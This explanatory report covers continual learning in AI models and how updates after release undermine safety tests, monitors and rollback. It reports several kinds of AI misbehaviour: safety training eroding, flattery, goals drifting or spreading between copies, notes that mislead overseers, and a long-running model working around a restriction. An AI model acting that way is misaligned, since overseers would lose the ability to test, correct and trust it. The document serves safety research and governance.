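These models are small. The largest Titans model in the experiments had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, though the researchers also fitted part of the Hope design to an existing model with 8 billion weights. Composer 2, by comparison, is built on a model with about a trillion. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. He also warned that a model with several learning systems running in parallel is hard to control, because "when something goes wrong, you don't really know who's making the mistakes".

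Even if forgetting were solved, a continually updated model would need a way to select which lessons to keep. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) studies how to train a model on logged chats, using each user's next message as possible feedback on the previous reply. If a user answers a draft email with "shorter, please", the lesson might apply to that email, to all emails or to everything the user asks for. Some messages give no reliable reason for a lasting change. The paper's method is therefore meant to learn both the change and the conditions under which it should apply. Cursor handles noisy feedback by averaging over very large batches, which isn't possible for a model learning from one person.

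### Will text be enough?

Researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve and whether it is necessary. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to fix, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December 2026, no developer has announced a product that does, unless text memory counts as continual learning.

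Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that developers who keep scaling up their current systems will eventually get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models without continual learning could still transform the world. The essay on a continual learning overhang defends learning through text by analogy with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. Context windows now exceed a million tokens, and agents can learn to condense finished subtasks into short summaries. In one system, this cut the text they had to keep in context by a factor of ten.

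Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, adds that many failures of deployed AI come from missing information. An agent may lack the current state of a code repository or a sensor's current reading, which earlier training could not have supplied. Qiu cites research in which a smaller model with a large store of documents beat a bigger model without one, at the same training cost. But he presents better context as a complement to training, and he notes that a model may fail to use relevant information in its context.

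The case for changing the weights is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor's agent uses tools whose behaviour is very hard to describe succinctly in a prompt, so the company trains the model to use them correctly. Dzhulgakov agreed that prompts can take a product only so far, though his company sells the means of training models. The overhang essay suggests that a model learning from text in its context probably only recombines concepts it already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. The experiment with Manchu and Kalamang gives some support to the case for changing the weights, but much larger models might keep both languages in context without difficulty.

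Much therefore depends on how much of what people learn at work they could write down. A note can easily hold a customer's preferences or a company's spelling rules, but it may not capture an engineer's sense of which parts of a large program are fragile. Written notes seem sufficient for most of what people now ask of chatbots, and they are much cheaper than continual updating.

The cost difference comes partly from how companies run their models. A server can process many users' requests together because they all use the same weights, and it would lose much of that efficiency if each user had different weights. The overhang essay therefore predicts that weight-level learning will first be used for updates that a developer computes offline and shares among many users. It also suggests that companies might pay for their own continually updated checkpoints, trained on their code, documents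 and internal messages. Such a company might retrain its assistant every night and still be able to restore the previous night's copy if an update went wrong.

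## How would learning after release weaken testing and rollback?

A company that retrained its assistant every night could restore last Tuesday's copy, but it would first have to know that copy was good. Developers now learn this mostly from tests before release. If a model keeps learning after release, those tests describe an earlier version, and the operator may have to choose among thousands or millions of saved states when something goes wrong. No developer has yet run a large general-purpose model that keeps learning in public, so the evidence consists of small experiments and a lot of argument.

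### Test results go out of date

A safety test result for a versioned release stays useful until the next release, provided the prompt and the surrounding software don't change much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens when the weights keep changing.

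Testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and isn't much help in attacking known security holes, so its developer releases it. Its weights then change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. As security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, it gets better at exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses a request, often saying that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth and are pleased when CodeBot complies, so it gradually refuses less. The few who are lying are pleased too, so user satisfaction doesn't show which refusals were right. After six months, both test results are out of date, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

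The more often a model is updated, the sooner a test result goes out of date. Suppose an outside institute needs two weeks to test whether a model gives meaningful help with biological weapons. If the developer deploys a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, it will have deployed 67 more by the time the institute reports. The latest may be almost identical to the one the institute tested, but nobody can tell that from the report.

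Testing every checkpoint would be expensive, as Chan notes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. Chan adds that a model may adapt to tests it is given repeatedly, especially if they become part of its training data. A developer can prevent this by pausing learning during a test, but an outside tester who can reach the model only through the public service can't, so the test conversations may go into the training data with everyone else's.

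Periodic tests also miss whatever happens between them. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) describes a "stability gap" in neural networks that learn one task after another. Soon after starting a new task, the networks lost much of their skill at earlier tasks, then recovered most of it before the new task ended. Researchers who tested only at the end of each task had not seen this drop, but in a deployed system, people would be using the model while it happened.

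Monitors that watch a model in use can also go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate them on the released model. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may later raise false alarms about requests the model has learned to handle properly, and it may miss new kinds of failure.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), looking for changes inside a model is a sensitive way to detect drift, but outside evaluators of closed models lack the access to do this. They have to question the model and have another AI model judge its answers, and some of the drift they appear to find is only noise.

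### Safety training loses the last word

Developers normally put safety training near the end of the process and then freeze the weights, so later training can't overwrite it. Owen Terry and co-authors, in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), call this a last-mover advantage and argue that continual learning removes it. Weight updates made during use come after safety training and can change the same weights.

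Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, but a model that keeps learning could acquire it after release. When a customer uploads a data set to a fine-tuning service, the provider can scan all of it at once, but a malicious user could feed dangerous material to a continually learning model in pieces that each look innocent.

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies in which researchers fine-tune a finished model on an ordinary task, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

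Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model, safety training on 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned copies of it, each on harmless data for one of three tasks, and sent each copy harmful requests from three standard collections. The copy trained on school maths problems gave harmful answers to 66% of the requests, the copy trained on Python code to 46.4%, and the copy trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones to only 6.2%. But when the researchers made one in ten of the film-review training examples harmful, the rate for that task rose to 78.3%.

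In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether the damage accumulates. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. After each subject they computed a safety score out of 100 from the model's refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its lack of social bias.

| | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
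| Safety score | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Points lost at this step | – | 13.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

Guo and colleagues think the losses shrank at the end only because the model was approaching a floor. The order of the first three subjects made little difference, since all six orders left a score between 40 and 45. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three subjects. Meanwhile, Llama's average score on the subjects it was learning rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and its general knowledge score fell by little more than a point. A release gate that tested only usefulness would probably have let all three updates through.

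Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on a similar sequence of general instructions, then maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 36.7% of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B to 44.2% and Qwen3-4B to 16.6%. Before this training, the rates were 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

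The training data was harmless here too. In a separate test, Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging examples tended to have very short answers, such as a category name, that differed sharply from the models' usual full replies. A filter that searched users' conversations for harmful content would not have removed these examples.

Bach and colleagues also draw on earlier research into a "safety basin", the range within which small random changes to a model's weights leave its refusals intact. Beyond that range, refusals collapse abruptly. If learning from use works the same way, a model could pass many tests in a row with little warning before it first failed one. In *SafeAnchor*, however, the scores fell step by step, though each drop was large.

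Researchers disagree about whether this loss of safety training is ordinary forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treat it that way. When they replayed stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new data during the new training, harmful answers fell below 1% on all three tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that general forgetting can't fully explain the loss. In that study, training on ten harmful examples quickly weakened the internal activity that accompanies refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Bach and colleagues tried a standard method for preventing forgetting, which more than halved the rate of harmful answers in Qwen2.5 but hardly helped Llama-3.1. A developer who stops a model from forgetting its ordinary skills may therefore still have to protect its safety training separately.

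These experiments only loosely resemble learning from real use. The models have between 4 and 8 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Composer 2's. The researchers trained them on clean data sets with known right answers and, in the basic runs, did nothing to protect safety. A company would be training on users' noisy reactions, probably in smaller steps, and it could mix in safety examples or refuse to deploy a bad checkpoint. But some real users try to break the model. The experiments are good evidence that safety training can wear away without anyone intending it, but we can't infer much from them about how fast this would happen in a commercial product.

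### Choosing what to restore

When OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the obvious version to return to was the one it had just replaced. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback. If OpenAI had been releasing a new checkpoint every five hours, it would have released about 24 in that time, and two users complaining on the same day could have been describing different ones. Nearly five of the 24 would have appeared during the rollback itself, unless OpenAI had stopped the training first.

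If a single checkpoint had been bad, engineers could have found it quickly with a binary search, but flattery learned from users' ratings might well have grown a little with every checkpoint. The engineers would then have had to decide how much flattery was too much, and rolling back further would have erased more of the other things the model had learned.

That loss is hard to avoid because a model stores useful and harmful lessons in the same weights. Suppose a hospital's assistant learns from the staff for six months. It picks up the wards' abbreviations and the pharmacy's ordering rules, but it also learns to leave out warnings that busy doctors tend to skip. Restoring the original weights would bring back the warnings, but the staff would have to teach the assistant everything else again. If the assistant had stored its lessons as notes, someone could delete the one about warnings. The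 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from weights.

A fault may also have no obvious connection with the training that caused it. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. They also cite "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other situations. Even if engineers could remove a single lesson, they might not know which one caused the fault.

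The choice becomes even harder if each user's copy learns separately. Chan imagines a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, or half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Developers would then have no single bad version to withdraw. A fault might affect one person's copy, or it might affect 10,000 copies to different degrees and have begun on a different day in each.

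Storage is not the main difficulty. Suppose a service has a million users, each with 100 MB of personal weights on top of a shared frozen model, and it keeps a daily snapshot of each user's weights for 30 days. The snapshots take up

1,000,000 × 100 MB × 30 = 3 petabytes,

which is less than twice what a year of full Composer checkpoints would need.

Testing the copies is much harder. Checking a million copies once a day would mean grading 200 million answers a day, even at 200 answers per copy, which is enough to detect only a large fault.

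The operator could test a sample of copies instead. If 1% of the million have a fault, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 100 copies have a fault, the sample will probably include none of them. Even if the tests detect the 1% fault, the operator still has to find about 10,000 faulty copies, and each may need to be restored from a different snapshot. The operator could reset every copy to the shared model, but that would also erase what the 990,000 sound copies had learned.

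### How a model's goals might change

The faults described so far are mostly bad habits or lost caution. Terry and his co-authors also worry that learning could change what a model is trying to achieve, and they describe three ways this could happen.

One way learning after release would weaken testing is through training data that nobody has chosen. Before release, a developer can pick the training tasks and remove any that reward bad behaviour. After release, a model that is still learning learns to do well at whatever job people give it. Terry and his co-authors compare this with people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. They also cite research in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had done it.

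An agent may also revise its goals by thinking about them. An agent trained to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and it might respond by ranking one above the other. If it has persistent memory, it can save that ranking and act on it from then on.

The agent might go further and treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this process value systematization. People do something similar when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise overall welfare. This can lead someone to care about animals or, in an extreme version, to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

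Researchers disagree about how likely agents are to change their goals by reflection, as Terry and his co-authors acknowledge. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same series, takes seriously the objections that agents may reflect only on how to reach their goals and that good training may give them goals that survive reflection. The post also says that continual learning largely doesn't exist yet in language models, so there are few systems on which to test either view.

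Finally, goals could spread from one copy of a model to another. Programming agents working on the same task already read a shared file of instructions. If many copies shared one memory, or shared updates to their weights, a goal that one copy acquired could reach the rest. Terry and co-authors cite an argument by Alex Mallen that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because a copy with that desire has a reason to pass it on. Some chatbot personas have spread in a roughly similar way, by persuading users to share prompts that bring out the same persona in other chats.

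Restoring one copy would not help for long if it then reread the same shared memory. The airline's assistant had the same problem with its saved notes.

The danger depends heavily on the kind of update. Terry and his co-authors call updates bounded if they can't take the system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint the developer tested, and legible if people can read what the system has learned. A short file of notes is usually both. Unrestricted changes to the weights are unbounded and, with current methods, mostly opaque. If a system starts to pursue a new goal, its operator has a good chance of seeing this in bounded, legible notes and can remove them. With unbounded, opaque updates, the operator may learn of the goal only from what the system does.

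Storing learning as text is riskier in one respect, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files could reproduce its personality by copying them, without stealing any weights.

Terry and his co-authors think it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public systems with unbounded, opaque updates. They expect that, without strong competitive pressure, companies will keep such systems mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them fairly often. The public would then still get versioned releases, while the company's own staff worked with a system that had changed since its last full test. But if open models with unbounded updates turned out to be much more capable, companies might feel they had to release such systems too.

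### Could testers forecast where a model is heading?

If testers can't examine every state a system passes through, they might try to predict where it will end up. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trial runs before release, in which copies of a system learn from simulated users while testers record how the copies' behaviour changes. They identify two possible obstacles, both known from the mathematics of changing systems.

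The first obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. In some systems, the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially. If the states are d₀ apart at the start, then for a while their distance after time t is roughly

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt),

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate of growth. Suppose the gap doubles every day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only ten days. Long-range weather forecasts fail for this reason, even though meteorologists understand the equations well. A learning assistant might be similarly unpredictable. One ambiguous reply in the first week could change what its user asks next, and therefore what it learns next.

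The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, or attractors, and the one it reaches can depend on where it starts. An assistant that often agrees with its user might encourage that user to bring it more opinions to approve, and the good ratings would make it agree even more. Another copy that began by correcting its user might attract requests to check things and settle into that role instead. Testing many copies that start out alike could therefore miss other end states.

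If every trial run ends harmlessly, the system may be harmless, or the testers may not have tried the conversations that lead to harm. One bad run shows that a problem exists, but ruling out problems requires knowing every state the system could reach. Attackers make this harder because they can search for rare inputs that no ordinary user would produce.

Both obstacles would also affect rollback. If a system is sensitive to small differences, a restored checkpoint that goes on learning won't repeat its earlier history, so it may avoid the old fault or develop a new one. If the system has several end states, a checkpoint saved shortly before the fault appeared may already be heading towards it. The operator would then see good behaviour for a while after the rollback, followed by the same decline.

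Pacchiardi and colleagues present these obstacles as plausible for AI systems that learn from use, but don't claim that anyone has demonstrated them in such systems. Effects can also oppose each other. For example, randomness may free a system from a weak attractor, while users who like its behaviour may keep it there. The researchers think developers may be able to design systems that avoid both obstacles, and that only experiments will show how common the obstacles are.

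### Could learning make correction easier?

A system that learns from use can pick up better behaviour as well as bad. The developer of a frozen model can change the prompt at once, but normally has to prepare a new release to correct the weights. A continually updated model could start training on the correction the same day. Terry and his co-authors think this training could be more robust than changing the prompt.

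Cursor's experience gives the idea some support. Its fixes to Composer's reward could reach users through the same short cycle as the faults.

But developers can also correct frozen models quickly. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) did so by placing a short sequence of trained numbers in front of each input. They trained this patch to make the model behave more like a safer one. For Llama 2 7B, the patch was only 0.003% of the model's size. In tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, the patched models came close to the safer models. A developer could send such a patch between releases to customers, who could remove it if it caused trouble, because the original weights would be unchanged.

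Fast learning also helps correct a fault only after someone has noticed it, and users who like the fault may keep teaching it to the model while engineers try to train it away. Terry and his co-authors add that a method that teaches a model new skills well may not correct its values equally well.

The case for readable memories is stronger. Overseers of a frozen chatbot can read its answers and sometimes its reasoning. If an agent also keeps notes in plain language, overseers can see what it has concluded over several months, including conclusions it hasn't yet acted on. A commenter on the post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is probably a better guide to its values than its answers are, and harder to fake.

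An agent with a detailed record of its past could also explain its decisions better, if it were honest. Today that record is often incomplete because the software discards earlier reasoning or shortens the conversation. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 did this by accident.

Notes can still mislead the people who read them. An agent whose weights also change might write "ask before deleting files" in its notes while learning from impatient users to delete files without asking. Terry and his co-authors cite a prediction that the faithfulness of memories will become a research topic. If the weights are frozen, overseers can at least test a note's effect by deleting it, giving the agent the same task several times and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

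## What could keep a continually updated model correctable?

Many of the safeguards that researchers propose for models that change through use extend routine software practices, such as saving old versions of code, testing changes before release and recording who changed what. Others are newer, such as a mathematical limit on how much damage an update can do. Companies already apply some of these safeguards to prompts, stored text and regular checkpoints. For large models whose weights keep changing in use, the safeguards are still proposals or small experiments.

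### Noticing a change and pausing the learning

The operator of a continually updated model can save its weights on a schedule, such as every midnight, and run the same tests on each snapshot as on an ordinary release. The operator can also compare each snapshot with a fixed reference version to catch slow drift.

*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, evaluates a sequence of updates. It scores each updated planner against the original, counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with different random choices, which helps show whether a decline came from the order of the updates or from chance.

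The benchmark carries out the planners' driving plans instead of scoring them against recordings of past drives, because the two methods can give different results. A planner that brakes late changes what the cars around it do next, and a recording can't show that. Testing a chatbot on old conversations has the same weakness, since a new reply would have led the user to say something else.

Release gates check an update after the system has learned it, while a gate on learning limits which experiences can cause a lasting change in the first place. For example, the hospital assistant that learned to drop warnings might learn from pharmacists' written corrections but never from a doctor skipping a warning. Pacchiardi and colleagues list gated adaptation among the designs they want developers to explore. Its drawback is that the gate will also block some useful lessons.

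*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends building the release tests from past incidents, so that every fault a company finds adds a test. An update that passes may run on real requests, with its answers hidden from users, before the usual staged rollout. Software then accepts the update or rolls it back, using criteria that people set beforehand. The survey acknowledges that strict checks also delay useful improvements, and suggests making them stricter for agents with high-impact tools than for assistants that can only read.

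An operator can also install a circuit-breaker, which pauses learning automatically when some measure crosses a threshold. The model keeps serving users with its weights frozen while engineers investigate, so a false alarm delays learning by a few hours but doesn't interrupt service. The breaker should also keep learning paused after a rollback, or the restored checkpoint may pick up the same fault. But a breaker reacts only to what it measures. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 would not have triggered one based on users' ratings.

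### Tracing a fault and undoing it

When a system's behaviour changes, engineers need to know what it learned and from where. Qiu recommends that operators save versions of both the memory and the weights, and that incident records include what preceded a harmful decision, which could be a retrieved passage, a tool's output, a saved note, a change of policy or a model update.

He also wants memory rollbacks and weight rollbacks to be separately auditable. The invented airline shows why, since its old checkpoint kept promising refunds until someone deleted the notes. With separate histories, engineers could test the old weights with the new memory, and the new weights with the old memory, to see which combination reproduces the fault.

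Such records are more informative for memory than for weights. A saved note can link to the conversation it came from. A weight update like Composer's averages over billions of tokens, so a record can identify the batch but usually not the sentence that caused the harm. Keeping the batch means keeping users' conversations, or at least pointers to them, for as long as anyone might want to investigate.

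Keeping most learning outside the weights could make a continually updated model easier to correct. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, puts recent facts and users' preferences in an external memory. A pattern that stays stable may eventually justify a weight update, but weight updates should be rarer than memory updates and come with regression tests, which check that old abilities still work.

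LinkedIn's customer-support system goes further and leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), the system carries nothing hidden from one session to the next, and any knowledge it keeps must be in a versioned file that has passed an evaluation. About once a week, software proposes better prompts and search settings based on recent performance, tests them against past cases and rolls them out in stages. If they fail in use, the system returns to the previous version. This slows learning, so a lesson from Monday's conversations may not reach customers until the following week.

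Assistants with personal memories are harder to roll back, because many of them add notes without saving earlier states. *ChronoMem* (2026) adds snapshots of the whole memory and a version history. A user can name a version or describe the earlier state in ordinary words, for example as it was before a cancelled trip to Berlin. The software finds the matching version, restores it and checks that the copy is intact. The researchers also wrote new tests, because existing memory benchmarks assume that a memory is never rolled back. Restoring the entire memory would also remove any good notes made after the snapshot.

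### Limiting how far an update can go

If each update can change only a little, a bad one will do less damage before anyone notices. *EMMA* (2026), a memory system for teams of AI agents, applies such a limit to notes and skills. Each accepted edit makes a small change to one entry. If the software rejects an edit, it returns the reason and the agent can try again, but after repeated rejections the memory stays as it was. The limits are the same for every model, so a more capable one can't make a larger or more destructive edit. Many permitted edits could still add up to a large change.

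Weights need a different kind of limit, because a tiny change to one weight may matter more than a large change to another. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues calculate how far each weight can move before the model might fail a stated requirement. They do this before the update, without knowing what data it will use.

The requirement is a number that must stay low, such as the share of wrong answers on a task the model has already learned. Write φ(θ) for that share when the model has weights θ, and δ for the highest share the developer will accept. The method looks for a region T around the current weights such that

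φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in T.

In the simplest version, T is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Any training method can produce the updates. If an update would move a weight outside its limits, the software sets the weight to the nearest limit. With limits of 1.8 and 2.2, for example, an updated value of 2.5 becomes 2.2.

Checking every set of weights in the box one by one is impossible, so the method calculates the worst case directly. Suppose a toy classifier gives a message the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels it hateful if the score is above zero. The current weights are 2 and −1, and a certain hateful message has the inputs 3 and 4, so its score is 6 − 4 = 2. If each weight may move by 0.2, the lowest possible score is

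1.8 × 3 − 1.2 × 4 = 0.6,

and no update inside the box can change the label. If each weight may move by 0.3, the lowest score is 1.7 × 3 − 1.3 × 4 = −0.1, so some updates could. In a real network, the software passes such ranges through one layer after another. It then counts how many test examples must keep their correct answers, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

A box that allows no movement is safe but prevents the model from learning, so the software searches for a large one. It alternates between widening the limits and penalising any widening that breaks the requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the largest boxes were not the most useful, because as the search went on it tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. They therefore save several boxes during the search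 and choose among them during training.

The guarantee holds for any new data, including data an attacker has chosen, and for any number of updates, as long as the weights stay in the box. A box calculated from the original checkpoint is therefore a good defence against slow drift, because it limits the combined effect of many small updates.

It depends on several assumptions. The original model must already meet the requirement. The test examples must be a random sample of the task, and the developer must have kept them out of training. Because a sample can be lucky, the method also needs a safety margin, which for a share between 0 and 1 is

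√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 examples and a 1% chance of error, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. To guarantee at most 10% wrong answers, the developer would need a worst case of 8.5% on the sample. With 1,000 examples the margin would be 4.8 points.

The developer must also be able to express the requirement as a number that the software can calculate. This is easy for labels such as "hateful" but much harder for flattery or dishonesty. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of questions in the sample, so the model could behave badly when users ask about something new, even while the guarantee still holds.

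Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small problems:

- A network with two convolutional layers and one further layer learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time.
- A larger image model, ResNet18, learned to tell new kinds of object apart, but after the first task only the classifier on top of it changed.
- A single layer of weights learned to detect hate speech, or to judge the sentiment of text in several languages, using the output of commercial language models that stayed frozen.

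The method often did about as well as standard ways of preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. However, its limits sometimes made the new task harder to learn. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the researchers used a small sample of the second task to decide which weights should be free to move, but developers of a general-purpose assistant would seldom know in advance what it will need to learn.

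Training on two tasks involving digits took about 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds without it. The slowdown is bearable, but the calculated ranges also become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, so the method has to allow for a worse case than could really occur. This may leave the early layers almost frozen. Nobody has shown that the method gives useful limits for an entire modern language model.

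### Letting a copy learn first

Where developers can't prove that a model will stay within bounds, they can let a copy of it learn in isolation and see what happens. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose doing this in a sandbox before release:

1. Testers copy the system, including whatever mechanism lets it learn.
2. The copy goes through a long series of sessions. Testers script some of them, simulated users who react to the copy's answers supply others, and a system that chooses its own tasks may pick the rest.
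3. The copy receives feedback from fixed rules or simulated users, or reflects on its own performance.
4. At regular intervals the testers freeze it, measure its abilities and tendencies, and then let it continue.

Repeating the process with many copies shows the range of ways the system can turn out. Testers can also include simulated attackers to find out how easily they can make a well-behaved copy misbehave.

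Suppose the makers of a homework assistant run 20 copies through a simulated school year. They freeze each copy ten times and grade 200 of its responses each time. Grading all 40,000 responses takes about 1,300 hours at two minutes each. Three copies end up giving pupils the answers. The makers now know this can happen and have records of the conversations that led to it. They know much less about how often it would happen, because three cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 38%. That estimate also applies only to pupils who behave like the simulated ones.

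Developers could also use the records to train another model to forecast how a live system's behaviour will change, since each record shows a state of the system, the interactions that followed and the resulting behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitoring model to report how uncertain its forecasts are. When the forecasts become unreliable, a circuit-breaker could pause the learning or roll it back.

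Forecasting may fail if small differences grow quickly or if the system has several stable end states. The researchers therefore suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast, for instance with contractive update rules. Under such a rule, two copies that go through the same experience become more alike. If each experience reduces the gap by 10%, about 12% of the original gap is left after 20 experiences. But the system also gradually loses the effects of its earlier experiences, which may include things its user wanted it to remember.

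Pacchiardi and colleagues don't expect developers to test a general-purpose system fully after every update. They see trajectory testing as one of several safeguards, along with filters and a system for collecting reports of problems after release, like those that track the side effects of medicines. This is still a proposal, and they recommend starting with the memory features of current products, which would show whether the method works before anyone needs it for changes to a model's weights.

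### Deciding to stop

Noticing a fault helps only if someone acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o even though some testers had doubts about it. A company can make such a mistake less likely by deciding three things in advance.

The company can name one person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, who may order a rollback without anyone's permission. That person should not also be responsible for the product's growth. The company can also agree on thresholds while nobody is under pressure. For example, it might pause learning if the rate of bad answers rises 1 point above that of the fixed reference version, and restore an earlier checkpoint if it rises 3 points. Without such a rule, people will argue about whether 3 points is serious when rolling back would be most embarrassing.

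Finally, staff can rehearse rollbacks, perhaps by moving a small share of traffic to a month-old checkpoint once a quarter and timing how long it takes. They may discover that a newer tool no longer works with the old version, or that nobody on duty has the password. Rehearsals take staff time and inconvenience a few users. Thresholds have a bigger drawback, since they will sometimes force the company to withdraw a version that was fine.

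OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause that worked. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In some cases, each step looked acceptable and only the whole sequence showed that the model was working around a restriction.

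OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

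OpenAI does not describe this model as learning from use, so the case is evidence about pausing and repairing a system but not about controlling its learning. OpenAI also does not explain who ordered the pause or whether the company had set thresholds beforehand. The pause was probably much easier because the users were a limited group of employees. A company that wants to try out a learning system could likewise keep the first one in-house, where it would be easier to stop.

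### What the rules require

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for years. A manufacturer must normally resubmit a device for review after a significant change, which is slow if the software improves every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the agency reviews them together with the device.

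The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a plan with three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer then does not need a new submission for each change the plan covers. The agency first finalised this guidance in December 2024, when it added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

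The maker of software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new types of scanner. The plan might require each version to find at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of 5,000 scans and to do no worse than the original on older scanners. A version that passes can go to hospitals at once. The plan wouldn't cover a change that made the software look for tumours too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission.

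This works because the maker knows what it wants to change and can measure success. The maker of a general-purpose model that learns from conversations has neither advantage, and the FDA is still deciding how to treat devices built on such models. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance.

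One question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Another is how makers of devices built on someone else's model can detect and respond to updates, which the model's developer may make at any time. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the FDA is asking this second question, and that the device maker must evaluate the finished device.

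*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, adds that a modified device would undergo the same tests as before it went on sale. The original results would serve as a fixed standard. By November, the FDA's paper had drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The provider must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't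 count as substantial. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later learning.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the first group of rules would have applied for only four months by December 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. The high-risk rules also don't cover most ordinary chatbots, and general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act.

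### Does regulation need a fixed object?

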